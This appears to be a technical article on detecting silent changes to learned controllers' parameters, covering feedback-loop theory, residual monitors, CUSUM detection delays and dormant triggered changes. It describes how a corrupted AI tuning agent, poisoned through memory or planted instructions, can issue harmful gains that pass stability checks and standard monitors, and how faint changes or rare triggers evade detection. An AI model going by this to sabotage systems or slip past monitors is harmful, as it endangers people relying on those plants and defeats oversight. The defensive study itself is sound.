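# Detecting silent changes to the parameters of learned controllers

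## What a learned controller's parameters do, and what an availability check sees

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical or technical process using a rule derived wholly or partly from data. Examples include a neural network that flies a drone and an ordinary industrial regulator whose settings an AI system keeps adjusting. The rule is stored in memory as a set of numbers, the controller's parameters. A person or a memory fault can change these numbers, and so change the steering. The program can then steer badly while still running, answering on time and issuing commands of ordinary size. Availability checks test whether a controller is running and answering in time. If a change, malicious or accidental, leaves all these checks passing, it is a silent change. The difficulty is finding out whether such a change shows in the controller's outputs or only in its memory.

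### The feedback loop

Controllers work in a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by NIST, the American standards institute, gives the standard description. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller, which computes a command from the reading and a target value, called the setpoint. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, then acts on the process, which changes the sensor's next reading and so the next command. Control engineers call the process the plant, whether or not it is an industrial one; a satellite, for example, is also a plant. Each cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes.

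A loop with a single parameter is enough to show what a parameter does. Let x(k) be the plant's deviation from its setpoint at step k, and u(k) the command:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + noise

u(k) = −Kx(k)

The gain, K, sets how strongly the controller corrects a given deviation. Substituting the second line into the first shows that, noise aside, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5K. The intended gain is K = 1, which halves the deviation at every step, so about 3% remains after five steps. If the stored gain changes to 0.2, the factor becomes 0.9, and the loop needs 29 steps to bring the deviation below 5% of its initial size.

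The altered loop is stable but slow. Any gain between 0 and 4 eventually brings this plant back to its setpoint, so an engineer who checked only for stability would pass K = 0.2. How much the slowness matters depends on what the loop controls. A delay that is merely a nuisance when heating a room could be dangerous in a car that takes nearly six times as long to return to its lane.

With no noise and the plant at rest, x is zero, so both gains produce the same command, exactly zero, until something disturbs the plant.

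### Which numbers a learned controller stores

Real learned controllers have many parameters, stored in several places. One kind of controller is a neural network policy, which turns measurements directly into commands. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, put one on a 1.2 kg quadcopter, where it replaced the entire chain of conventional controllers in PX4, an open-source autopilot. The network takes fifteen numbers describing the drone's state, passes them through layers of 64 and 32 units, and outputs four motor commands. It has 3,236 weights and biases. The researchers trained it in simulation, converted it into a C array and built it into the autopilot's firmware, so an authorised change to the weights requires rebuilding and reflashing the firmware.

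The controller's behavior also depends on a number outside the network's 3,236 parameters. PX4's manual, *Neural Networks*, describes a thrust coefficient that rescales the network's output. Users may tune it when the drone flies too aggressively or responds too little, and lowering it gives more thrust.

Satellites have the same arrangement. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, the program that decides which way a satellite points. The team trained it on the ground and uploaded it to InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. The controller's normalised inputs and its three outputs all lie between −1 and 1. Software then multiplies each output by the maximum torque of a reaction wheel, 2 millinewton-metres. Halving that stored maximum would halve every command without changing any of the controller's weights. InnoCube's conventional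 controller, which the team flew for comparison, does the same job with two hand-tuned gains and a scale factor for one axis.

Some networks learn by imitating another controller, such as model predictive control (MPC), instead of by trial and error. At every step, MPC predicts the plant's path some way ahead and solves an optimisation problem to find the commands that minimise an objective while respecting set limits. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a trained network may replace the optimiser when computing time is the only drawback. However, the optimiser's explicit guarantees generally do not carry over to the network, according to *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025). An auditor can read a temperature limit in the MPC problem and an engineer can edit it, but no single weight in the network corresponds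 to that limit. To change it, the engineer has to change the optimiser and train the network again.

An AI system can also stay outside the loop and set the gains of a conventional controller. This is usually a PID controller, which has one gain each for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. PID controllers run the vast majority of industrial loops, as *GA-Agent* (2026) notes. In a worked example in *When control meets large language models* (2026), a language model proposed gains of 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4, and the loop rose to its target in under a second and overshot by about 20%. The method in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) has the model return the three gains in machine-readable form. Software then tries them on the process, measures the response and requests new gains if the response fails set criteria. In *GA-Agent*,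 the language model instead sets the bounds and weights of a numerical search, which finds the gains. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) has the model compare PID with two other types of controller and tune the parameters of each.

The chemical-process and roll-to-roll work tuned controllers against simulations. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses live tuning, in which an agent sends a new gain matrix to a running controller every so many control steps. It calls the path from agent to controller the "parameter channel". In a classical system, engineers fix the gain in advance, or a verified, deterministic supervisor updates it by a bounded, auditable rule. With an agent, the gain depends on the agent's weights, prompt and current context. This makes an unauthorised change harder to define, because nobody can say in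 advance which gains the authorised agent will issue next.

| Form of controller | Parameters it relies on | Who may legitimately change them |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network policy | Weights and biases; input normalisation; output scaling; limits | Developers, by retraining and installing a new build or file; operators, for the settings left open to them |
| Network imitating MPC | The same, with the optimiser's limits and costs absorbed into the weights | Control engineers, by changing the optimiser and training again |
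| Conventional controller with gains from an AI agent | Gains, setpoints, limits; further upstream, the agent's own weights, prompt and memory | The agent, at each update; engineers, who set the bounds and maintain the agent |

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gives a cautious account of how much of this runs in real plants in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it issued with eight other government bodies, from seven countries in all. According to CISA, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies and balancing loads, while language models typically sit in the business network. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

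### Integrity and availability

Availability means that a system works when needed. Integrity means that it has not been altered without authority. NIST ranks both above confidentiality for industrial systems, and it lists blocked or delayed information and modified software or configuration settings as separate kinds of incident. A crashed controller is unavailable, whereas one running with K = 0.2 has lost its integrity but still passes any availability check based on timing. The standard remedy for lost availability is a spare, which may not help here because a backup that loads the same altered file steers just as badly.

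An attacker can make such a change in much the same ways as in other software. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampering during packaging, and warns of "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect". Eslami and Yu describe two more routes for gains that arrive over a network at runtime. An attacker can swap the gain on its way from agent to controller, or can corrupt the agent itself by poisoning its memory or planting instructions in text that it reads. A corrupted agent sends the bad gain through the proper channel, so authenticating the channel does not help against the second route.

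Accidental changes don't require anyone to have access to the parameters. *NAPER* (2025), a paper on protecting neural networks from such faults, explains that hardware faults, radiation and electrical disturbances can all flip bits in stored weights and biases. The effect can look mild. In the running example, flipping one particular exponent bit in the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers turns a gain of 1 into 0.25, and the loop then takes 23 steps instead of five. Flipping the exponent's top bit makes the gain infinite, which is far worse but much easier to detect.

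A wrong configuration file can cause harm even when none of its bits are corrupted. The network that ships with PX4 is suited to one drone frame. According to PX4, it might work on others, but the manual recommends training a new one for a different vehicle. A technician who flashes the stock build onto the wrong drone therefore gets a controller that boots, responds and perhaps even flies, but whose uncorrupted parameters were intended for another machine.

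### What the usual checks test

A heartbeat is a message that a controller must keep sending to show that it is alive. PX4 takes commands from an external computer only while that computer sends such a signal at least twice a second. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes the stream as "proof that the external controller is healthy". If the stream stops for longer than a set timeout, the drone leaves the mode and tries to land or takes some other failsafe action. Over the drone protocol MAVLink, the commands themselves serve as the heartbeat. Over ROS 2, a robotics framework, the heartbeat is a separate message, and PX4 will not trigger a failsafe if the commands stop while the heartbeat continues. This check therefore doesn't detect wrong commands either. PX4 does check content in at least one case, ignoring an attitude command whose orientation is zero or not a finite number,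 but a gain of 0.2 doesn't produce such a command.

A watchdog is a timer that resets the machine, or triggers some other recovery, unless the software restarts the timer in time. A missed or badly timed restart indicates a fault, as the documentation of CentOS, a Linux distribution, explains, but a punctual one shows only that the code that restarts the timer still runs. The *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (release R20-11) from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for cars, describes much more thorough checks. The supervised program reports to the manager as it reaches marked points in its code. The manager checks whether periodic code runs too often or too rarely, how long the program takes to get from one point to another, and whether it reaches the points in a permitted order, so with enough marked points it can catch a program that skips a step.

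All of that concerns when code runs and in what order. The same instruction multiplies the deviation by −K for both gains, and a network of fixed size does the same multiplications in the same order whatever its weights are. AUTOSAR also cautions that a memory failure in the watchdog manager can cause it to report wrongly that all is well, so that no reset follows.

Response-time limits fail for a similar reason. On the quadcopter of Hegre and colleagues, a full pass through the control loop takes 137.6 microseconds, including 93.4 for the network. New state data arrive 650 times a second, so the controller uses about 9% of the available time. Altering the weights would leave the number of operations, and so the timing, essentially unchanged. An optimiser that runs online is a partial exception, because changing its objective or constraints can change the number of iterations it needs. Replacing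 the optimiser with a network that imitates it removes both the delay and this timing clue.

Operators often add a test that each command lies within a permitted range. Unlike an availability check, this test depends on the command's value, so it stops gross errors such as the infinite gain. It does little against K = 0.2. For a deviation of 1, the intended controller commands −1 and the altered one commands −0.2, so any limit that allows the first also allows the second. The test is even weaker on a controller like InnoCube's, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 before scaling. Where software enforces that interval, no choice of weights can push a command out of range.

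The makers of such checks sometimes acknowledge this limit. In the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, *Plane Failsafe Function* lists things that the failsafe for fixed-wing aircraft will not do, including detecting flight software that "is not operating correctly".

### What a monitor may read

Anything better has to compare what the controller does, or what it stores, with what it ought to do or store. Four things are open to a monitor, and they differ a good deal in how much they reveal. For the running example, starting from a deviation of 1 and leaving out noise, they look like this:

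| What the monitor reads | Intended gain, K = 1 | Altered gain, K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands alone | −1, −0.5, −0.25 | −0.2, −0.18, −0.162 |
| Commands with the controller's inputs | Each command is −1 times the deviation | Each command is −0.2 times the deviation |
| The plant's response | Deviation of 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Deviation of 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| The stored parameter | 1 | 0.2 |

Commands alone are the weakest evidence about a controller's parameters. The intended controller would send the same sequence as in the right-hand column if the deviation had started at 0.2 and some outside influence had made it fade slowly. Knowing the inputs as well removes that ambiguity here, because dividing a command by its input gives the gain, but no such division exists for a network with 15 inputs and 3,236 parameters. Inputs and outputs are easy to keep, and CISA tells operators to log and monitor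 them for AI components.

The plant's response is what people care about, and a monitor can read it without access to the controller. But a sticking valve or a heavier load can also make a plant sluggish, so a slow return to the setpoint does not by itself show that the parameters have changed. Simple versions of this check compare the plant's state with fixed limits. On InnoCube, software that Djebko and colleagues call a Safety Cage checks telemetry this way and shuts the AI controller off when a value breaches its limit. In the running example, a limit on the deviation would not be breached, because the deviation only shrinks from its starting value.

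An output-only check uses one or more of these signals and never reads the controller's memory. It depends on movement, because at rest and without noise every signal it could read is zero under either gain. A parameter-side check reads or measures the stored numbers themselves, for example by hashing them, and works just as well on a plant at rest. It requires access to the memory, a trustworthy way to read it, and a way to tell what the numbers should be. The last requirement is simple to meet for weights that change once a year. In the simulated vehicle of Eslami and Yu, however, the agent issues a new gain every second, so a reading of 0.2 shows what the gain is but not whether it is right.

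A monitor can also watch changes as they arrive. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Parameter* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, revised in October 2026, recommends that field controllers let only certain users, such as engineers and field technicians, alter parameters, and that operators be able to verify each change. For detection, it suggests looking for writes that come from an unapproved source or carry a value outside the documented safe range. These measures would stop a crude intruder, but they would miss a flipped bit, which involves no write. They would also miss a corrupted agent, because it is an approved source and its gain of 0.2 falls inside any safe range that an engineer has set by checking only that the loop stays stable.

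## Theory: when altered parameters show in a control loop's signals

A flipped bit or a corrupted agent leaves no suspicious write behind, so a monitor has to detect the change through its effect on the loop. Even when the sensors report the plant's state accurately, apart from noise, and nobody alters a signal in transit, the most common kind of model-based monitor misses a changed gain altogether. Other monitors detect it after anywhere from one sample to several thousand. An attacker who also falsifies measurements can hide far more.

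### Excitation and identifiability

A controller with parameters θ gives the command π(x; θ) on input x. A monitor can tell θ from another setting θ′ using a record of inputs and commands if the record contains at least one x for which π(x; θ) and π(x; θ′) differ. Otherwise, the record fits both settings equally well. Parameters are identifiable when the loop's signals suffice to determine them, and excitation is the variation in those signals that makes this possible.

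With the single gain of the running example, any nonzero deviation reveals a change. In general, n gains require n linearly independent inputs to reveal every possible change. For example, a controller with one gain for position p and another for speed s computes u = −K₁p − K₂s. If a change raises K₁ by 0.2 and K₂ by 0.1, the command shifts by −0.2p − 0.1s, which is zero whenever s = −2p. A plant that glides back to its setpoint at an exponential rate of 2 per second satisfies this condition the whole way. A recording of only such returns would fit both the old and new gains, however long it was, but a gust that pushed the plant off this path would reveal the change.

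Some changes to a neural network's parameters do not affect its output for any input. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the stored parameters but leaves every command unchanged. An output-only check therefore cannot fully recover the parameters, but it does not need to in this case because the controller works as well as before. A hash of the weights would still flag the swap.

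Large movements can also make the alteration undetectable. If the actuator in the running example cannot go beyond ±1, the intended controller reaches that limit at a deviation of 1 and the altered controller reaches it at a deviation of 5. Beyond 5, both controllers command the limit, so their outputs are again identical.

### The reference copy

The most direct use of this principle is a reference copy, a trusted duplicate of the intended controller that receives the same inputs. Its commands are compared with the running controller's but not sent to the actuator. If both run the same deterministic software on the same type of processor, any difference is evidence of a change, and there need be no false alarms. Different processors may round differently, so the engineer must allow a small tolerance. The change is then detected at the first input for which the two commands differ by more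 than the tolerance. In the running example, this is the first sample at which the plant is noticeably off its setpoint, for both K = 0.2 and K = 0.9.

A million matching commands show that the controller agreed with its copy on those million inputs, but not that it would agree on an input unlike any of them, which is where a dormant change would act. Even a year of matching commands is a very narrow test if the controller has only held a plant steady in calm conditions.

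The copy must also receive the real plant's measurements. If it steered a simulated plant instead, it would soon receive different inputs, and its output would differ for that reason alone. If the controller has memory, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller, the copy must start with the same memory. Somebody must also know the intended parameters. Where an AI agent sets the gains, a copy loaded with the gain the agent sent would expose a substitution in transit, but it would not expose a bad gain issued by a corrupted agent, because the copy would use the same bad gain.

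### Why the standard residual does not change

Model-based monitors in control engineering mostly model the plant rather than the controller. An observer, a model of the plant running alongside it, takes in each command and predicts the next measurement. The residual is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. A common alarm rule, the chi-squared test, squares the residual, divides it by the variance that noise alone would produce, and compares the result with a threshold. Leaks, jammed valves and broken sensors make the plant depart from its model, so the residual grows.

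A changed gain has no such effect, as Eslami and Yu derive in a few lines. For the running example, let the measurement be y(k) = x(k) + v(k), where v is sensor noise and w is the noise acting on the plant. Let x̂ be the observer's estimate of the deviation and L the weight that it gives to new measurements. Then:

Plant: x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k)

Observer: x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + 0.5u(k) + L[y(k) − x̂(k)]

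Subtracting the observer's line from the plant's gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = (1 − L)e(k) + w(k) − Lv(k)

The command cancels out, and the gain K cancels with it. The residual is e plus sensor noise, so its statistics are the same for every gain. For example, at a deviation of 1, the altered controller commands −0.2 and the plant moves to 0.9. The observer receives the same −0.2 and also predicts 0.9, so the residual is zero. With the intended gain, both would have gone to 0.5, and the residual would again be zero. Eslami and Yu prove this for linear plants with any number of states, and the result holds however far the altered gain drives the plant from its intended path.

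The cancellation depends on the observer receiving the command that the actuator actually applies, as it normally does when it sits beside the controller. This arrangement is useful because it keeps the state estimate accurate whatever the controller does. An observer that instead calculated the intended controller's command and used that would predict 0.5 against a measured 0.9, giving a residual of 0.4. The cancellation also depends on an exact linear model. Real plants depart from their models, so a violent enough response might leave some trace in the residual, but an engineer can hardly rely on modelling errors for detection.

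### A residual for the controller

The plant and the controller each impose a relation between a loop's measurements and commands, but the standard residual tests only the plant's. A loop with m measurements and p commands supplies m + p signals, while the observer's residual has only m components, so a whole space of signal changes leaves it at zero. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a residual derived from the controller, with p components. Together the two residuals cover every direction in which the signals can depart from normal, apart from a few special cases tied to the loop's dynamics. This coverage is "structural", meaning that it ignores noise and alarm thresholds, and a parameter change still shows only if the loop's signals vary.

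The version in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the controller as the system under test. A twin of the controller on the plant's side predicts the command from the measurements, and the controller residual is the actual command minus this prediction. In the running example, this residual is (1 − K)x, which is zero with the intended gain, 0.8x with K = 0.2 and 0.1x with K = 0.9. Xue and colleagues apply a chi-squared test to each residual and interpret the two results as follows.

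| Plant residual | Controller residual | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | Below threshold | No fault and no attack |
| Above threshold | Below threshold | Fault in the plant, a sensor or an actuator |
| Below threshold | Above threshold | Stealthy attack |
| Above threshold | Above threshold | Fault and stealthy attack together |

An altered gain falls in the third row. The label "attack" would be wrong if a stray particle had flipped a bit, since the scheme has no category for a fault inside the controller, but the label still points the operator to the right component. The plant's response alone could not identify that component. Suppose the gain is still 1 and a sticking valve passes only a fifth of each command. The plant then follows x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k), and the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, as it is with K = 0.2 and a healthy valve. The residuals distinguish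 the two cases, because the sticking valve raises the plant residual and the altered gain raises the controller residual.

The twin needs the controller's reference input, which is the target the controller follows. The plant's side generally has no live access to that signal, so Xue and colleagues restrict their scheme to targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. An AI agent that keeps changing the target would violate this restriction. If nobody is tampering with signals in transit, an engineer could avoid the problem by putting the twin next to the controller, where the target is available.

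The twin's correction term can also hide an altered parameter. If a controller accumulates past errors and its twin starts later, the two hold different totals and would disagree permanently without a correction, even with identical parameters. The twin therefore keeps adjusting its memory to bring its commands closer to those it observes, even when the controller has been altered. If the gain on the accumulated error changes, the residual is large while the error is moving, but once the plant settles, the twin can adjust its total until its command matches the controller's again. A reference copy without the correction, started from the same memory, would continue to disagree with the controller.

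Xue and colleagues tested their scheme on a linear model of a drone's longitudinal motion, launching attacks at the 200th step. Attacks that falsified commands and measurements together raised only the controller residual, and a plant fault alone raised only the plant residual. Their experiments did not alter gains, and the demonstrations by Ding and colleagues also involved falsified signals. The case for using the controller residual to detect altered parameters therefore rests here on algebra rather than experiments, but it is strong because the residual is designed to test whether the commands follow the intended rule.

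### How long detection takes

When a monitor cannot access the controller's commands, for instance because the manufacturer keeps them internal, it has to infer the change from the plant's response, where every sample is noisy. Theory provides a fairly precise estimate of how long that takes.

The standard tool is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score. At each sample it computes how much more probable the new reading is under the altered loop than under the intended one, takes the logarithm, and adds it to the score. A score below zero counts as zero at the next sample, so a long healthy history cannot build up credit against a later change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold h:

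S(k) = max[0, S(k−1)] + ℓ(k)

Here ℓ(k) is the logarithm of the probability ratio. The running example is a first-order autoregressive process, meaning that each deviation is a fixed multiple of the last one plus noise. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, give the ratio for such processes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. For a factor that changes from 0.5 to 0.9, it reduces to:

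ℓ(k) = 0.4x(k−1) × [x(k) − 0.7x(k−1)]

The number 0.7 is halfway between the two factors. After a deviation of 2, a next reading of 1.8, the altered loop's average, adds 0.32 to the score. A reading of 1.0, typical of the intended loop, subtracts 0.32. After a deviation near zero, the score hardly changes whatever the next reading is, which again shows the need for excitation. In *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data*, Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2015) give the expected evidence in one sample as half the squared change in the factor times the squared deviation.

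The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h samples, so one false alarm per million samples needs a threshold of at most ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. The delay then follows from how fast the score climbs after the change. Call the average climb per sample D. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the intended behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With γ for the mean number of samples between false alarms:

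delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in the output of language models, explains the formula this way: each sample supplies D units of evidence, and a test needs ln(γ) units to meet the limit on false alarms. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become rare, no test can have a shorter worst-case delay than the formula gives. His result covered independent samples, and later work extended it to dependent ones, such as those from a control loop.

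For a loop whose factor changes from a to b, with noise as the only excitation, the formula in Polunchenko and Raghavan gives:

D = (b − a)² / [2(1 − b²)]

With K = 0.2, a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, so D = 0.16/0.38 = 0.421 and the delay is 13.8/0.421, or about 33 samples. With K = 0.9, a is still 0.5 but b is only 0.55, so D falls to 0.0018 and the delay grows to about 7,700 samples.

D does not depend on the size of the noise. Stronger noise hides the controller's effect but also moves the plant more, and the two cancel exactly. They would not cancel if the sensor were imprecise, because movements smaller than the sensor's error provide little information.

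These figures are approximations. The value of 0.421 is a long-run average, reached once the altered loop has settled into its wider swings. In the first sample after the change, the plant still moves as it did before, and the expected evidence is only 0.107. This adds about four samples to the 33. For very faint changes, the formula overestimates the delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) replaces ln(γ) with roughly ln(γD) in such cases and proves this for independent samples. If the result also holds for the loop, the 7,700 falls to about 4,100.

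Reducing false alarms from one per million samples to one per billion raises the detection delay for K = 0.2 only from 33 samples to 49. Engineers will often need the stricter setting. For example, the quadcopter of Hegre and colleagues receives new state data 650 times a second, so one false alarm per million samples would mean one every 26 minutes on average. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky warn that when samples depend on one another, a long mean time between false alarms does not guarantee a low probability of one in any given period, so they prefer to limit that probability directly.

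A harder problem is that the designer must choose in advance which change to test for. The score built for K = 0.2 climbs, on average, only if the loop's factor is above 0.7, meaning a gain below 0.6. If the gain has gone to 0.9, the score drifts downwards and the change can persist undetected indefinitely. A score built for K = 0.9 does detect K = 0.2, though it takes about 140 samples instead of 33. Neither score would detect a gain that had become too high. If the change is not known in advance, the monitor therefore has to run several scores side by side, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

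One way to shorten the detection delay is to push the plant on purpose. Polunchenko and Raghavan extend the formula to a constant push. For K = 0.9, pushing the plant at every step by one standard deviation of the noise cuts the delay from 7,700 samples to about 1,700, and a push three times as strong cuts it to about 240. However, the intended controller then holds the plant 2 units away from its setpoint, or 6 with the stronger push, compared with a standard deviation of 1.15 for the plant's normal variation.

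Recording the commands helps much more. Suppose the monitor measures each command with a random error of 0.1, a tenth of the noise acting on the plant, and compares it with the command the intended gain would have produced. For K = 0.9, D rises from 0.0018 to about 0.72, and the delay drops to about 19 samples, far fewer than any statistical refinement of a test on the plant's response could achieve.

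### When slow detection means little harm

The change to K = 0.9 takes thousands of samples to detect, but it is fairly harmless. A deviation takes six steps instead of five to fall below 5% of its initial size, and the plant's mean squared deviation rises by 7.5%. With K = 0.2, the mean squared deviation nearly quadruples. The small difference in behaviour at K = 0.9 explains both the long delay and the limited harm, but other changes that escape detection for long may still matter.

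For costs that add up over time, such as wasted energy or worn parts, the conclusion fails. Count the harm as the extra squared deviation per sample, and multiply it by the delay for one false alarm per million samples:

| Altered gain | Delay in samples | Extra squared deviation per sample | Total before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 3.93 | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 193 | 0.95 | about 180 |
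| 0.9 | 7,700 | 0.10 | about 770 |

The mildest change does the most total harm, about six times as much as the crudest, or about three times as much with the corrected delay of 4,100 samples. This is because the harm per sample, measured as extra squared deviation, shrinks in proportion to the change in the gain, whereas D shrinks with the square of that change. The delay therefore grows faster than the harm per sample falls. Ramtin and colleagues prove more generally that if harm per sample scales as D to a power below 1, total harm is greatest when D is of the order of 1/γ, where a true alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one. In the running example, that point is near K = 0.998, where the change would go unnoticed for several hundred thousand samples and the total harm would be around 1,000.

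This result reverses if the intended gain already minimizes the cost in question. For squared deviation in this plant, the best gain is K = 2, which makes the loop's factor zero. Any small error in that gain adds exactly 2D per sample to the cost, so the expected total before the alarm is 2 ln(γ), or about 28, however faint the change. Near an optimum, a change that is harder to detect also does less harm per sample, so an operator need not worry much about slow detection. Real controllers are seldom optimal for every cost that matters, since designers trade accuracy against energy use, wear and safety margins. A faint change can therefore still do enough harm on any of those other measures to be worthwhile for a patient attacker.

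A loop's signals may not reveal an altered gain in time to prevent sudden harm. When the plant is barely disturbed, its signals carry little information about the controller, and the disturbance that exposes a bad gain may be the emergency that requires the correct one. In a loop with several interacting states, the harm can also occur within a second.

### A gain that passes the stability check

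One example is Eslami and Yu's simulated vehicle. Its model has four states: sideways velocity, rate of turn, distance from the desired path, and roll angle. The controller steers the front and rear wheels every 0.05 seconds, using a gain matrix that an AI agent may replace once a second. Before a new gain takes effect, software checks that the loop would be stable.

The check computes the spectral radius of the matrix A − BK, which multiplies the state at each step to give the next state. This matrix replaces the running example's single factor when the system has several state variables. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues and determines the long-run rate at which deviations shrink or grow. If the spectral radius is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out. In the running example, it is the absolute value of 1 − 0.5K.

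The state may make a large excursion before it settles into its long-run behavior. A second quantity, the worst transient gain Γ, measures this as the greatest factor by which the size of the state can exceed its starting size at any later step. In a stable loop with one state, Γ is always 1, because the deviation only shrinks. With two states, it can be larger. Suppose the first state shrinks by 10% a step, and the second does the same but also has the first state's current value added to it at each step. If the first starts at 1 and the second at 0, the second climbs to 3.9 by the ninth step before it decays, although the spectral radius is only 0.9. The excursion comes from the way the states feed into one another, and it can occur well inside the stable range.

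The vehicle's intended gain gave a spectral radius of 0.854 and a Γ of 3.07. With one altered gain matrix, the spectral radius rose only to 0.908, so the gain passed the stability check, but Γ rose to 244.3, nearly 80 times the original. The vehicle's state peaked 20 steps after the change and then decayed to zero, as expected for a gain that passes the check. The four states have different units, so the factor of 244 can't be read as a distance, and real wheels would reach the end of their steering range long before the linear model's peak. Eslami and Yu expect this saturation or a departure from the lane, either of which would mean losing control of the vehicle.

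Twenty steps take one second, which is also the interval between the agent's updates. A controller twin with the intended gain could raise an alarm at the first command that differed, but something would then have to take over within that second. The standard residual would stay at its normal level throughout.

Eslami and Yu also simulated a slow drift, in which each update moved the gain a little further. Every update passed the check until the loop became unstable, after 138 seconds in one case and 149 in another. They also derived a guaranteed minimum number of updates before instability can occur, which a supervisor could in principle use as a countdown. For this vehicle the guaranteed minimum is two updates, which is far too low to be much use.

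Their remedy is to judge each gain by what it would do to the loop, using two monitors that work on the gain itself. The first tracks the stability margin, 1 minus the spectral radius, and applies a change-detection test such as CUSUM to the margin's history, which would expose a steady drift long before the margin reached zero. The second computes Γ for every proposed gain and rejects any gain whose Γ exceeds a set maximum. In the vehicle, the margin fell only from 0.146 to 0.092, which might pass for ordinary retuning, but Γ was 244, which would exceed any sensible maximum. In the running example, setting K = 0.2 leaves Γ at 1 but lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, so only the margin monitor could respond.

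Both check the parameters, as a hash does, but they need no record of the correct value. They therefore suit a controller whose gains keep changing, and they can also expose a corrupted agent. Eslami and Yu note a simpler defence against substitution in transit, in which the controller returns the gain it received and the agent compares it with the one it issued.

The two monitors are still proposals, and nobody has measured their false alarms. They would also leave some room for an attacker. Eslami and Yu prove that when the plant allows this kind of transient growth, requiring only a spectral radius below 1 does not bound Γ. A stricter limit on the radius, combined with a limit on how far the gain may move, does bound Γ, but the vehicle's altered gain kept the radius below 0.91, so the bound can still be dangerously high. Computing Γ directly is safer, and it is practical because the peak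 of a stable loop always comes after a finite number of steps.

The calculation requires a reliable linear model of the plant and a controller that is a single gain matrix. A neural network policy has no such matrix. An engineer could approximate the network with a different matrix at each operating point, but would then be checking the approximation rather than the network, and only at the chosen points.

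## Theory: changes that no output-only check can find

Checking a neural network at chosen operating points doesn't establish how it behaves on the inputs in between. A dormant change alters the commands on only a few rare or specially chosen inputs, so these checks can miss it. It leaves evidence in almost no samples, whereas the running example's gain of 0.2 leaves some in every sample away from the setpoint.

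### Waiting for a rare input

Suppose that a fraction p of operating inputs reveals the change, that each input is an independent draw, and that a reference copy flags the first differing command. The chance that n inputs all miss the change is (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance as small as d, the monitor needs about this many inputs:

n = ln(1/d) / p

If p is one in a million and the required confidence is 95%, then d is 0.05, ln(1/d) is 3.0 and n is 3 million. Running 3 million inputs at 100 per second takes 8.3 hours.

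The wait depends much more on how rarely the change shows than on the confidence required. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the wait by 2.3. If the change shows on one input in a billion instead of one in a million, the wait is a thousand times longer, almost a year. Correlation between samples also lengthens the wait. Two readings ten milliseconds apart are nearly the same, and if the plant needs ten seconds to reach a really different state, collecting 3 million independent inputs also takes almost a year. In live operation, the first input that reveals the change is also the first on which the change affects the output.

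An attacker who picks the trigger, meaning the input that activates the change, can make p far smaller. If a trigger for the drone network of Hegre and colleagues required each of the 15 input values to lie in one particular tenth of its range, and the values were independent and evenly spread, p would be 10⁻¹⁵. At 650 inputs per second, the wait would be about 146,000 years. Real input values are neither independent nor evenly spread, but an attacker can still choose a combination that normal flight never produces. Then p is zero, and the owner has to search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to occur.

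### Secret test inputs

A defender can record the controller's answers to a secret set of test inputs before installation and check later that they are still the same. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) calculated how likely a change is to pass this check. They count a change as successful if it moves the output by no more than a small tolerance on every test input and by at least a chosen amount on the trigger input. The attacker can edit the system but knows only an upper limit on the number of tests and the radius of a region that contains the network's internal representations of them. The theorems also assume a reachability condition, which requires that real inputs exist whose representations come close to the points the attacker wants to use.

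Under these assumptions, secrecy gives little protection. The paper works out a case with 2,500 tests and a 200-dimensional representation. If the attacker can hit a desired point to within 1%, the first theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 95.6%. Within 5%, the guarantee drops to 10.5%. The third theorem also assumes that the tests are random draws that do not bunch together, and its guarantees for the same two cases are 99.9% and 99%.

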